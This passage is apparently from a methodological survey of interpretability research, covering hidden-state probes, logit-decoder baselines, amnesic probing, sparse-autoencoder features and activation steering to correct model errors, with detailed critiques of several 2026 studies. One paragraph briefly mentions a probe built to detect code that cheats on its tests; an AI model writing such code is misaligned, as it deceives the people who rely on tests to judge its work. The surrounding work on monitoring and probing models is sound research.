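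The looped-model study fixed this problem by compressing the hidden states before adding the other features. A baseline of question features and the model's token probabilities then scored 0.681, and hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline still raised its score by about 0.05. Two signals can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so comparing their separate scores cannot show that either is redundant.

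### Whether the output already contains the signal

When a probe finds the right answer on prompts the model gets wrong, the information may have been lost between the hidden state and the output, but the probe's success alone does not establish this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer was right on 73.9% of the model's errors, 37 times the rate of random guessing. The paper presents this as support for the view that the right answer was "present but not used".

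The example of a model that always gives the same answer, from Ravulapalli and Chadha, shows why that inference is unsafe. In its original form, the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final hidden state is $R = Z$, and the logits for the two answers are

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2).$$

A probe on $R$ gives the right answer on every input the model gets wrong, but so does a decoder of the logits that answers 1 whenever the second logit is above −1.5. The remaining uncertainty about $Z$ is 0 bits given the hidden state, 0 bits given the logits and 1 bit given only the model's answer.

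A fair test compares a decoder trained on the hidden state with a decoder trained on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on two training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using prompts with six pairs and 25 possible answer words. They trained one logistic decoder on the final hidden state and another on the 25 candidate logits for the same prompts, with different wording in the training, validation and test prompts. At the last checkpoint, the model got 193 of 250 test prompts wrong. On those errors, they found no advantage for the hidden state. The logit decoder's log loss minus the hidden-state decoder's was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162.

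This is weak evidence that the hidden state has no advantage, because both decoders had barely learned the task and better ones might differ. Each had only 20 training examples per answer word and was then tested on unfamiliar wording. On the model's errors, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, while picking one of the six words in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The model's own second choice was right more often than either decoder, on 43 of the 193 errors (22%).

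Fitting can have large effects, as it did at the earlier checkpoint, where the logit decoder's loss was 1.811 lower than the hidden-state decoder's, with an interval that clearly excludes zero. By the data processing inequality, an ideal decoder of the final hidden state cannot do worse than an ideal decoder of the logits. Both fitted decoders were close to random guessing, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that the hidden-state decoder, with 2,048 inputs, made many confident mistakes that the logit decoder, with 25 inputs, avoided.

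The test also covers only the final step of the network. In another of Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, probes at the best layer were about 32 percentage points more accurate than probes at the last layer. So even if the logits kept everything in the last hidden state, they might lack information that probes can easily read from the middle layers.

On another task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found stronger signs that the probes' signal was redundant with the output. Six models had to track the value of a variable through a short Python program. On the models' errors, probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline rate. But the probes did not beat a logit decoder in any of the six models. Without that comparison, the probes would seem to have recovered information that the output had lost.

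### How much of the output to compare with

The answer also depends on how many logits the comparison includes. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while its hidden state has only a few thousand numbers. Each logit is a dot product with the normalised hidden state, so the full list of logits normally determines that normalised state. The comparison can lose information about it only when it keeps fewer logits.

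Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this in three models that answer questions about images. They asked questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?", then trained linear probes to predict other details of the picture from the hidden states or from some of the logits for the first word of the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes:

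| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Shape | Size | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| About 500–600 logits | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| About 30–40 logits | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Only the 20 highest logits visible | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |

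The two answer logits alone retain almost no information about the object. A probe on several hundred logits does about as well as a probe on the hidden states for the object in the question, but somewhat worse for the rest of the scene. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that details not mentioned in the question remained in the logits. A decoded colour would therefore be new information to someone who sees only "yes" or "no", but almost entirely redundant to someone who sees a few dozen logits.

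### Output confidence

A probe trained to predict errors may mostly be measuring the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested this with probes for a model's loss on each token, meaning how little probability it gave to the token that came next. The main controls were the probability of the model's top choice and the magnitude of the hidden state. Carmichael converted every quantity to ranks, removed the parts of the probe's score and the loss that the controls could predict, and correlated what was left.

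In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between probe and loss was 0.549. Controlling for the top choice's probability cut it to 0.283, and also controlling for the length of the hidden state made almost no further difference. Adding the entropy of the output distribution, which reflects how the model spread its probability over all tokens, reduced it to 0.196. Across 13 models from six families, the two main controls removed an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation.

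Carmichael also used a stricter control, a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the last layer. In GPT-2, a probe at the best middle layer had a correlation of 0.290 after the two main controls, and 0.099 remained after this one, so the middle layer gave some information that the predictor did not get from the last layer. In the final version of Pythia-1.4B, only 0.003 remained, so for that model and property, the middle layer's signal was redundant with what the predictor could extract from the last layer.

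*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests what hidden states add to a broader baseline. Two models answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In one, the models had to recall the standard identifiers of weaknesses and attack techniques, and the probes had to detect invented identifiers. In the other, the models answered multiple-choice questions. The baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples.

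To keep thousands of hidden dimensions from swamping the rest, they used *stacking*. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of information, so that each contributed one score, and then trained another classifier to combine the scores. The full model differed from the baseline only in having one more score, from the hidden states. These are the AUROC values:

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
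|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | +0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | +0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | +0.060 |

The hidden states predicted errors best on the identifier task, but they also added least there. With Qwen, knowing which identifier the model had given was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A better way of extracting the hidden-state signal raised its score when used alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding it rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

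The gain also shrank as the baseline improved. Llama's multiple-choice answers tend to include explanations, and adding the full explanation to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. The gain also depended on the reader. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the gain from the hidden states was 0.029 with logistic regression but 0.005 with a small neural network, with an interval that included zero. If Li and colleagues had tried only the neural network, they might have concluded that the hidden states were redundant.

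### A protocol

These results suggest a procedure for testing a decoded signal:

1. Decide in advance what gain would matter. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, required a probe to beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC before they would credit it with using information from the hidden states.

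2. Keep related examples together when dividing the data, and choose the layer and the regularisation on examples that play no part in the final score. Two calls from the same conversation, or two answers to the same question, should never fall on opposite sides of the split. Sun and Kazakov tested each conversation with a probe trained on all the others.

3. Build a strong baseline from the text. To predict whether a long piece of reasoning would end in a correct answer, Subhnil and colleagues used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. A classifier based on decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 8 billion, against 0.81 for the hidden-state probe in both. Logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse, and would have made the probe look more useful than it was.

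4. Train a decoder on the logits as well, with the same examples and the same care, and include measures of confidence. State how many logits it receives.

5. Train the joint predictor with and without the signal on identical splits. If one input has far more dimensions than the other, compress it or use stacking.

6. Check that the procedure finds nothing when there is nothing to find, and something when there is. Sun and Kazakov retrained their probe 500 times on shuffled labels and got an average AUROC of 0.491 and a maximum of 0.565. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also includes a feature that encodes the outcome. If a procedure misses even that, its failure to find a gain means nothing.

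7. Report an interval for the difference, resampling whole groups of related examples and scoring both predictors on the same resamples. To support a claim of redundancy, the interval has to exclude every gain large enough to matter. An interval that merely includes zero may reflect too little data, as in the Pythia comparison. The probe of Subhnil and colleagues did better than the text baseline by an amount whose interval lay entirely above zero and below 0.05. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than they had decided to count.

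### Why a frozen network can behave differently

Every test in this protocol trains a new reader, but a frozen network keeps its existing reader. Injecting a signal that is redundant for a trained reader can still correct a frozen one, as the earlier example with $h = (2, -0.5)$ showed.

A signal can also carry new information without changing the output. The frozen reader in that example was $r = (0.1, 1)$. Adding a vector along $(1, -0.1)$ leaves its score unchanged, because $0.1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.1) = 0$. The output would stay the same even if the size of that vector encoded the true answer and the hidden state contained no information about it.

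A real network can differ just as sharply from the probes trained on it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical data, and used it to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. Predictions from brightness measurements alone explained 86.9% of the variance, and adding images raised this to 93.1%. The researchers traced most of the improvement to one of the twelve *attention heads* in the first layer, units that work in parallel in the attention part of the layer.

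They then ran a version of conditional probing. They took the network's internal representation from the run without images, added the head's output from the run with images, and trained a probe to predict redshift. If the head's output contained the useful information in readable form, this probe should have done nearly as well as one trained on the full representation with images. But a probe given the head's output averaged over the whole image closed only 5% of the gap between the two representations, and one that kept the parts of the image separate closed 10%. By this test the head is almost redundant, yet when Zhang and colleagues set its output to zero, the variance explained fell by 5.2 percentage points, most of the 6.2 that the images had added. The later layers, together with the predictor trained on top of them, could use the head's output in a way that none of the probes reproduced.

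The Pythia comparison has the same limitation. It showed no difference between decoding the hidden state and decoding the logits, but at the same final checkpoint, injecting the decoded answer corrected many of the model's errors.

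## Do later layers use what a probe can read?

Researchers usually test whether later layers use a decoded property by removing it from the hidden state and checking whether the output gets worse.

### Removing the decoded property

Subtracting the hidden state's component along the probe's direction rarely removes the property completely, because a network can store the same property several times. Suppose a hidden state stores one value twice, as $(z, z)$, and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Subtracting the component leaves $(0, z)$, and a new probe can still read $z$ from the second coordinate.

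To deal with this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe on BERT's hidden states, removed its directions, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

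| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
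| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's word predictions depend on part of speech, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes decoded them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage from removal. The row for grammatical role is weak evidence, because removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state did nearly as much damage. The phrase-boundary result, however, comes from words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. This small effect suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries.

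A second control was similar to re-injection. Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it, so Elazar and colleagues added the true label back as an extra vector and let the later layers adapt. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. With the word masked, it rose from 33.3% to 66.5%, well above BERT's 57.0% before any removal. But BERT did not have the true part of speech of the masked word, and a probe could only have estimated it, so this gain is not evidence that a decoded label would help.

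Later work has focused on how cleanly the removal works. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two alternative methods intended to remove the target more precisely. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single probe direction cannot show whether a network needs a property, whatever the result, and recommends fitting a new probe afterwards to see what is left. When its experiments erased everything a linear probe could find, they showed that the readable representations did matter to the models' behaviour. In every pretrained model tested, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. An experimenter who picks an injection layer by probe accuracy may therefore pick a poor one.

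The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on which outcome is measured. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve mazes using two internal states. Ablation barely changed the accuracy of individual output tokens, but it cut the rate of valid paths by 32.5% for one state and 8.5% for the other.

### Splitting a probe into features

A probe direction usually mixes many things the network represents, and the later layers may use only some of them. A *sparse autoencoder* helps to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, a probe's score is approximately

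$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe read layer 20 and separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features once by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and once by how much a small change in the feature's activity would change the gap between the logits for "True" and "False".

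The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance but still a small minority. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed. To form a "shared" set of 16, they had to go further down both lists and keep the features that appeared in each.

| Removed from the hidden state | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
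|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating 54 shared features raised the share of changed answers to 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, though it moved the probe's score much more than ablating the shared features did. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, shared features still changed more answers than probe-only ones, but the gap narrowed, with 12.2% changed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

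The title overstates these results. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the later layers do respond to what the probe reads. Removing the features in the table's first row had almost as much effect. Those features were selected for having the largest contributions to the probe's score, counting activity as well as alignment, without using the output. Judging features' importance from the probe's weights failed. Ranking them by sensitivity alone also failed, because the effect of a tiny change to a feature doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

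An intervention can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a second probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, and found that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating features changed hardly any of the probe's predictions on the real hidden states, so they could not use the method to identify what that probe was reading.

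### Present but not used

The strongest claims that a network encodes an answer but doesn't use it come from probes that can read the correct answer when the network gets it wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports a probe that did this on 73.9% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors in one task. The prompt assigns a value to each of two keys, then adds 256 tokens of filler that repeats the wrong value a dozen times, and the model must give the first key's value. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy on errors fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, where one key receives several values in turn and the model must give the first, the probe's accuracy on errors was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

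The paper compares these figures with random guessing among about 50 candidate words. As in the lock and mutex task, a fairer baseline is guessing among only the values in the prompt. Such a guess would be right half the time in the easier task, and a third of the time in the harder one if the prompt contains three values, as in the paper's example. Only the 73.9% clearly beats this baseline, and the paper doesn't compare even that figure with a logit decoder.

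The gap between what a probe can read and what a model can report is clearer when researchers plant the signal themselves. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. Early in the model's training, a linear probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the probe was at 99.1% and the model at 89.6%. The signal was there almost from the start, and the model learned to report it later. Even with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, because an untrained network's layers still carry the disturbance forward, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network knows which sentence was altered.

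Information can also be only partly present in the hidden state. Dai, Wang and Xie (*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, 2026) showed vision-language models a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight and other attributes, and asked for a set of cards that met several constraints at once. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but found a valid set in only 19.75% of problems with eight cards. Dai and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of four smaller models just before the answer. On the eight-card problems, probes for whether a given card belonged to the solution had AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.729, while probes for whether the model was about to answer correctly had AUROCs of only 0.521 to 0.611.

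Dai and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had found the solution and then failed to say it. A probe can exploit information that the model does not use successfully when it generates an answer, and separate guesses about each card need not add up to a valid set. An AUROC of 0.7 is also modest, and a probe could achieve part of that score by detecting which cards are cheap. One explanation for the lower correctness scores is that one of the models gave only 23 valid answers in 400 problems, which leaves a probe few examples to learn from.

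They tested whether later layers use this information by copying hidden states between runs. They altered one card so that it looked attractive but broke the constraints, and kept the cases where this made the model give an invalid answer. With four cards, copying all the prompt's hidden states from the unaltered run into block 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B restored a valid answer in 87.9% of cases, while states from an unrelated problem restored none. The eleven blocks after that point could therefore still turn good states into a valid answer. Copying the states into block 27 instead restored only 3.0%, although eight blocks remained. The copied states contain far more than the facts a probe decodes, so the experiment does not show that those facts alone would be enough.

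### What else the probe might be reading

When a model reasons in writing, the hidden state just before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to produce that word. A probe that decodes "queue" one token before the model writes it may be reading only the next word and nothing about the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the next word from the final answer using a synthetic puzzle in which the written reasoning mentions several candidates. They trained two probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer.

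In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe decoded the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 23.4%, but decoded the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, against a baseline of 18.6%. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B. The final-answer probe could detect a weak signal, since it picked up a faint artificial trace of the answer that Han and colleagues added to the hidden states. An ordinary answer probe would have hidden the difference between the two results. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. This rise looks like the model forming a decision, but it could equally be the model preparing to output the word.

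The same paper contains a counterexample. On multiple-choice questions, with a different kind of probe, Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option it would mention. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option. So the words a model is about to write cannot explain every successful answer probe. Nobody yet knows what reversed the result, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed.

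Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict Qwen3-8B's own answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so feeding its prediction back into the model would mostly repeat the mistake.

In an exploratory test on the puzzle, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate with the one before another. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer hardly ever changed. Since a hidden state can have a large causal effect on the next word and almost none on the final answer, anyone who claims that later layers use a signal needs to specify what they use it for.

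The correctness probe of Subhnil and colleagues only narrowly beat their text baseline, which suggests that a probe may also rely on a cue visible in the text. They also tried to find the step after which a piece of reasoning could not be rescued, and no single probe did better than a rule that used the length of the reasoning to predict a late step. How a probe is trained can matter as much as the hidden states it reads. They compared attempts ruined by one step with attempts that the model could still have rescued. One probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored the ruined attempt higher in 76% of pairs, and a differently trained probe on the same layers did so in 40%.

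### Steering without decoding

Conversely, a vector can change the output even when no decoder finds the answer in the hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average final hidden state of 15 prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average for 15 prompts without them. Adding this vector to a new prompt is fixed-direction steering, so the vector cannot contain any particular country's capital.

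Nadaf tested 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, comparing steering with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. The lens succeeded if the right token was among its top ten on more than 10% of examples, and steering succeeded if accuracy exceeded 10%. Both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Nadaf had expected many cases where the answer was decodable but steering failed, and found three. In the other ten, steering worked and the lens failed. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of those ten, and every decoder failed in the remaining five.

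Those five are weaker evidence than they seem. Three involve the colours of objects, and so few colours are common that a probe can ignore the object, list the usual colours, and almost always have the right one in its top ten. Nadaf's control for such shortcuts rightly disqualified these probes, but a probe that read real information about the object would have had almost no chance of passing either.

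The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated words, but the lens was scored only on the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88.0% on capitals, while the lens showed the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer, even after steering. At the last layer, the lens is the model's next-token prediction. If Nadaf included that layer, then probably either the model was writing the capital a token or two later or the lens was scored against the wrong form of the word.

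The basic point doesn't depend on the five cases. Passing the function vectors through the readout gave mostly meaningless tokens, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. The vectors appear to specify a computation that the later layers carry out.

### What each pattern predicts for re-injection

The effect of removing a signal is an imperfect guide to the effect of adding more of it. If removal changes nothing, the later layers were not relying on the signal, but they might still respond to a stronger version or to one in a different form. Re-injection has the most to offer in this case, because the network currently gets no benefit from the information. If removal hurts performance, the later layers already respond to the signal. Strengthening it could then correct errors where a competing signal is slightly stronger, but it could also overturn right answers when the probe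 is wrong.

When a probe relies on features that don't affect the output, adding its weight vector to the hidden state should raise the probe's score and do little else. So a higher score after injection is not evidence that later layers use the added signal. The experimenter needs a direction that changes the output, and a gold-target control will show whether the chosen direction does.

If the probe reads the next word or the answer the model is about to give, re-injecting its signal should change almost nothing, since it pushes the model towards the output it would have produced anyway. Researchers can test for this beforehand by scoring the probe against the true answers on questions the model gets wrong, using readings from well before the model names any candidate. A probe that reads only a sign of trouble in the text can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, which may be a good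 reason to try again, but it provides no better answer to inject.

The effect of feeding back a partial signal is harder to predict. Hints about which cards belong to a solution could help if the later layers can combine them with the constraints, but the models in Dai and colleagues' experiments were bad at combining facts. Where steering works without decoding, there is no decoded signal to feed back. A function vector may still raise accuracy by changing the task the model performs.

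## Why has pushing activations along a probe's direction often failed to fix errors?

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) inspired much of the early confidence that steering could correct a model's mistakes. The method trains a truthfulness probe on the output of each attention head, selects the heads whose probes are most accurate, and shifts those heads' outputs towards the "true" side while the model writes its answer. This raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

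Shifting activations along the probes' own weight vectors raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, not far above the 31.2% for random directions. Shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. A model can also become more truthful by saying less, since one that answers every question with "no comment" never says anything false. The researchers found that gains in truthfulness came with some loss of helpfulness.

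On TriviaQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, the method added only 1.5 points. It likely helped more with popular misconceptions because these often have well-known corrections, so the model could already produce both answers and the push only had to change which one it gave. Adding the same vector for every question cannot supply a name or date that the model never learned.

Later results were mixed. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that steering methods did not improve many models and sometimes made performance worse. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that a push of constant strength can turn right answers wrong, and that adapting the strength gave much better results on TruthfulQA. In 2026, three studies reported that steering corrected few errors or none, even though probes could detect something about those errors.

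### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 messages about patients and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

The steering vector was the average hidden state for the hazards the model had flagged minus the average for those it had missed, scaled to length one. It was added at layer 23, at the last token. At strength 1, the vector corrected 5 of the 79 misses but lost 5 of the 65 correct detections. A random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At strength 10, the steering vector corrected 19 and lost 4.

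Basu and colleagues subtract the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and describe the result, 53 percentage points, as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. However, the two measures are on different scales. The probe was right on 96% of messages and the model on 70%, which is still a large difference, but the probe may have reached its accuracy by an easier method than recognising hazards.

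A physician wrote 200 of the study's 400 messages, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages, of which only 12 contained a hazard. A probe that detected only a message's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83, because the physician wrote 92% of the hazardous messages and 73% of the harmless ones were real. Its accuracy would be 80%, higher than the model's.

The probe also worked almost as well at the start of the network as at the end. Its AUROC was 0.964 at the first layer and lowest at layer 3, at 0.954. Basu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a message, and this early in the network the average reflects little more than which words the message contains. A classifier trained on the words alone might have done nearly as well. Without that baseline or separate scores for the two sources, the probe's success is poor evidence that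 the model had recognised the hazards.

Some of the model's 79 misses were scoring errors. An automatic parser searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined parser raised the measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, which removes about half of the misses. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering results, because the same parser scored the answers with and without steering. But that parser's scores also determined which cases were used to build the steering vector, so the vector may partly encode a way of phrasing advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

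Several other gaps make the result at strength 10 hard to interpret:

- Basu and colleagues describe no split between the cases used to build the vector and the cases used to test it.
- They had no time to run a random control at this strength. At strength 5, the vector gained 10 cases on balance and a random direction lost 6, so its direction probably did matter.
- They don't report how many of the 256 harmless messages the steered model flagged. A push that made the model call every message urgent would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections.
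- The benefit was still growing at the highest strength they tried, so 19 corrections may not be the most this vector can achieve.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards. This neither corrected any errors nor introduced new ones, and raising random features had the same result. They suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention. But passing a hidden state through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes at least a few answers, so a fault in the intervention could also explain why none changed.

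### Wrong answers to trivia questions

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. The researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, computed the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added it at a single layer just before the model began its answer. They tried three strengths in each direction. In all 42 combinations of model, strength and direction, steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers.

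The probes were not strong predictors of errors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with 410 million parameters or more, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors better than the probe did. The gap in AUROC ranged from 0.023 in Pythia-1.4B to 0.101 in Pythia-6.9B, where confidence reached 0.761 and the probe 0.660. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can be read before the model writes anything.

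A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising, even for a method that doesn't work. The seven models gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers, so trying six steering strengths on each would mean more than 14,000 failed attempts. Random disturbances normally correct a few errors by luck, as the random direction did in the triage study. Roy and colleagues also report 0% when the models sampled their answers at random, even though asking again should sometimes produce a correct one.

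The errors could have persisted because the push had no effect at all, or because of a problem with the scoring. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, or whether the same code could steer a model in a way already known to work. They suggest that either the direction correlates with errors without causing them or they pushed in the wrong way, and say that their experiments can't distinguish the two.

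GPT-2 Small answered 13% of the questions correctly and had probably never learned most of the other answers. Even a perfectly implemented push along a fixed vector could not have supplied those answers. At best, it could favour a right answer that the model already ranked close to first.

### Errors in mathematical reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the AUROC was 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then scaled the probe's weight vector to length one, giving $\hat{w}$, and changed the hidden state during generation to

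$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. Setting $\alpha = 8$, the highest value tested, reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The smaller model's accuracy rose by at most 3 points, and at $\alpha = 8$ it fell by 6. The larger model gained 4 points at $\alpha = 8$, which would be 8 problems out of 200, but showed no steady trend at lower values.

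Yuan and colleagues may also have pushed activations along the wrong direction. They trained the probe on standardised hidden states, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Using such a probe on ordinary hidden states requires dividing each weight by the same standard deviation. The simplified code in the paper's appendix leaves this step out, and the full experiments may have done so too.

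They also used the probe without steering, by generating several solutions to each problem and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. With twelve solutions per problem, this gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for picking at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the twelve was right for 88% of the problems. In the larger model, choosing with the probe did slightly worse than picking at random.

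A probe with an AUROC above 0.95 may still be poor at telling wrong solutions from right ones to the same problem, if most of its success comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. Yuan and colleagues checked for that with 18 problems that the smaller model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Wrong solutions scored higher than right solutions to the same problem, but only by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The probe's signal therefore mostly reflects difficulty, and pushing activations against it doesn't make a problem easier.

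In a last experiment, they took problems that the models solved on only some attempts and replaced hidden states with states from a correct attempt, blended the two, or subtracted the error direction as before.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blended with 30% of the correct attempt's states | 52% | 20% |
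| Blended with 50% of the correct attempt's states | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, $\alpha = 2$ | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Replacing or blending hidden states can't establish that, because both methods change everything else in the state too. Two solutions to the same problem also contain different words at the same position, so a blend mixes the states for two different half-finished sentences. However, when Dai and colleagues copied hidden states between two versions of a prompt that differed in a single card, the model recovered its right answers.

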